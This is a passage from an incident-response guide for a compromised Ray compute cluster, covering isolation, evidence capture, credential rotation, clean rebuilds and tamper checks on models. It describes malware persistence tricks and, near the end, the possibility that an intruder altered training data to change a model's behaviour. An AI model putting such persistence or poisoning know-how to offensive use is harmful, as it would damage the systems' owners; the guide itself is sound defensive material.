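#### 1. Isolate the cluster

The team should cut off all four Ray nodes, not just the one that raised the alert, because a job can run on any of them. They should leave the machines switched on for now and allow only an administrator's connection. On AWS, changing a security group can leave existing connections open, so they should also check that old connections, such as reverse shells, have ended. One reverse shell in the 2025 Ray campaign stayed open for 22 hours.

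Isolation doesn't stop an intruder from using stolen credentials elsewhere. The team should immediately disable the Ray nodes' cloud role and end its current sessions, then replace the other credentials later.

#### 2. Preserve the evidence

The team should save the contents of memory first, before restarting any machine. The miner that Wiz described had already deleted its files, so a restart would have destroyed the best remaining copy, which was in memory. It should also save Ray's job history, which may disappear when the head node restarts because Ray normally keeps it in memory. The team can then take disk snapshots and copy the gateway, network and cloud logs to an account that the compromised machines can't reach.

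If there might be a rootkit, someone should examine the snapshots from a clean machine, since commands run on the infected one may not show the intruder's files. A small team without forensic experience should at least keep the snapshots for a specialist. Evidence helps establish when the intruder arrived, which determines how far back the next steps must go.

#### 3. Replace every credential the machines could read

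The logs may show that an intruder opened one file, but the InferD program was written to collect everything it could find. The list should therefore cover what the account could read, whether or not there is evidence that someone read it:

| Where the credentials are | What to replace |
|---|---|
| Process settings and configuration files | Database passwords and keys for outside services such as OpenAI or Hugging Face |
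| The Ray nodes themselves | Ray's token, SSH keys and local passwords |
| Command history and old job logs | Any password someone typed or printed |
| The cloud account | The role's credentials, and any stored password that the role could open |
| Kubernetes, if the team uses it | The cluster's credentials and any Secrets they could read |

The team should replace the credentials from a clean computer and keep the new ones off the old machines, or the intruder may be able to steal those too. It should start with credentials that can create others, such as a cloud administrator's key. It then has to check what the old credentials were used for, because the intruder may have created a new cloud user that still works after the credentials are replaced.

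Oligo warned that an SSH key stored in a machine image may give access to every other machine made from that image. Replacing the key on only one Ray node would leave the rest exposed.

#### 4. Rebuild from a clean image

Deleting the malware is unreliable because attackers often leave several ways for it to return. The SANSAR attacker stored a rootkit loader in the boot image, the files a machine uses to start, so the rootkit could return after every restart. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), an analysis that Claude produced, describes a backdoor that has five ways to return and adds a line to the user's own Python scripts.

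The image has to be older than the intrusion. Before connecting the new machines, the team must also fix the weakness the attacker used, which for this cluster means turning on Ray's token authentication and closing its ports. A clean node with the old settings could be infected again within hours.

Copying a home directory or application folder onto the new machine can also bring the intruder back. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes an attack on the image-generation program ComfyUI that added a fake "GPU Performance Monitor", which downloaded the malware again every six hours. The attackers also changed the workflow that ComfyUI opens at start-up. The team should reinstall add-ons from their original source and compare its own scripts with a copy in version control that the intruder couldn't change.

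#### 5. Check models and data for changes

The simplest check is to compare each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with one the team recorded before the intrusion and stored elsewhere. A different hash means the file has changed. If the team has no such record, it is safer to download public models again and restore datasets from an earlier backup. Restored pickle files still need the precautions described earlier.

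The team should also check the models it has published, since an intruder with a Hugging Face token could have replaced one. Each model's page keeps a history of changes that the team can compare with its own releases. Ollama users should download their models again from a trusted source, because recent versions of the backdoor in Rogue Authority's analysis use fake models to put a mining library on Ollama servers.

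A model trained while the intruder had access is the hardest case because there is no earlier hash to compare it with, and the intruder could have changed the training data or code and then changed it back. Oligo raised this possibility for the ShadowRay victims but didn't describe a confirmed case. Testing the model may reveal obvious damage, but a small change in behavior could easily go unnoticed. If the model matters, the team should retrain it from the last checkpoint saved before the intrusion, using data from a backup made before then.
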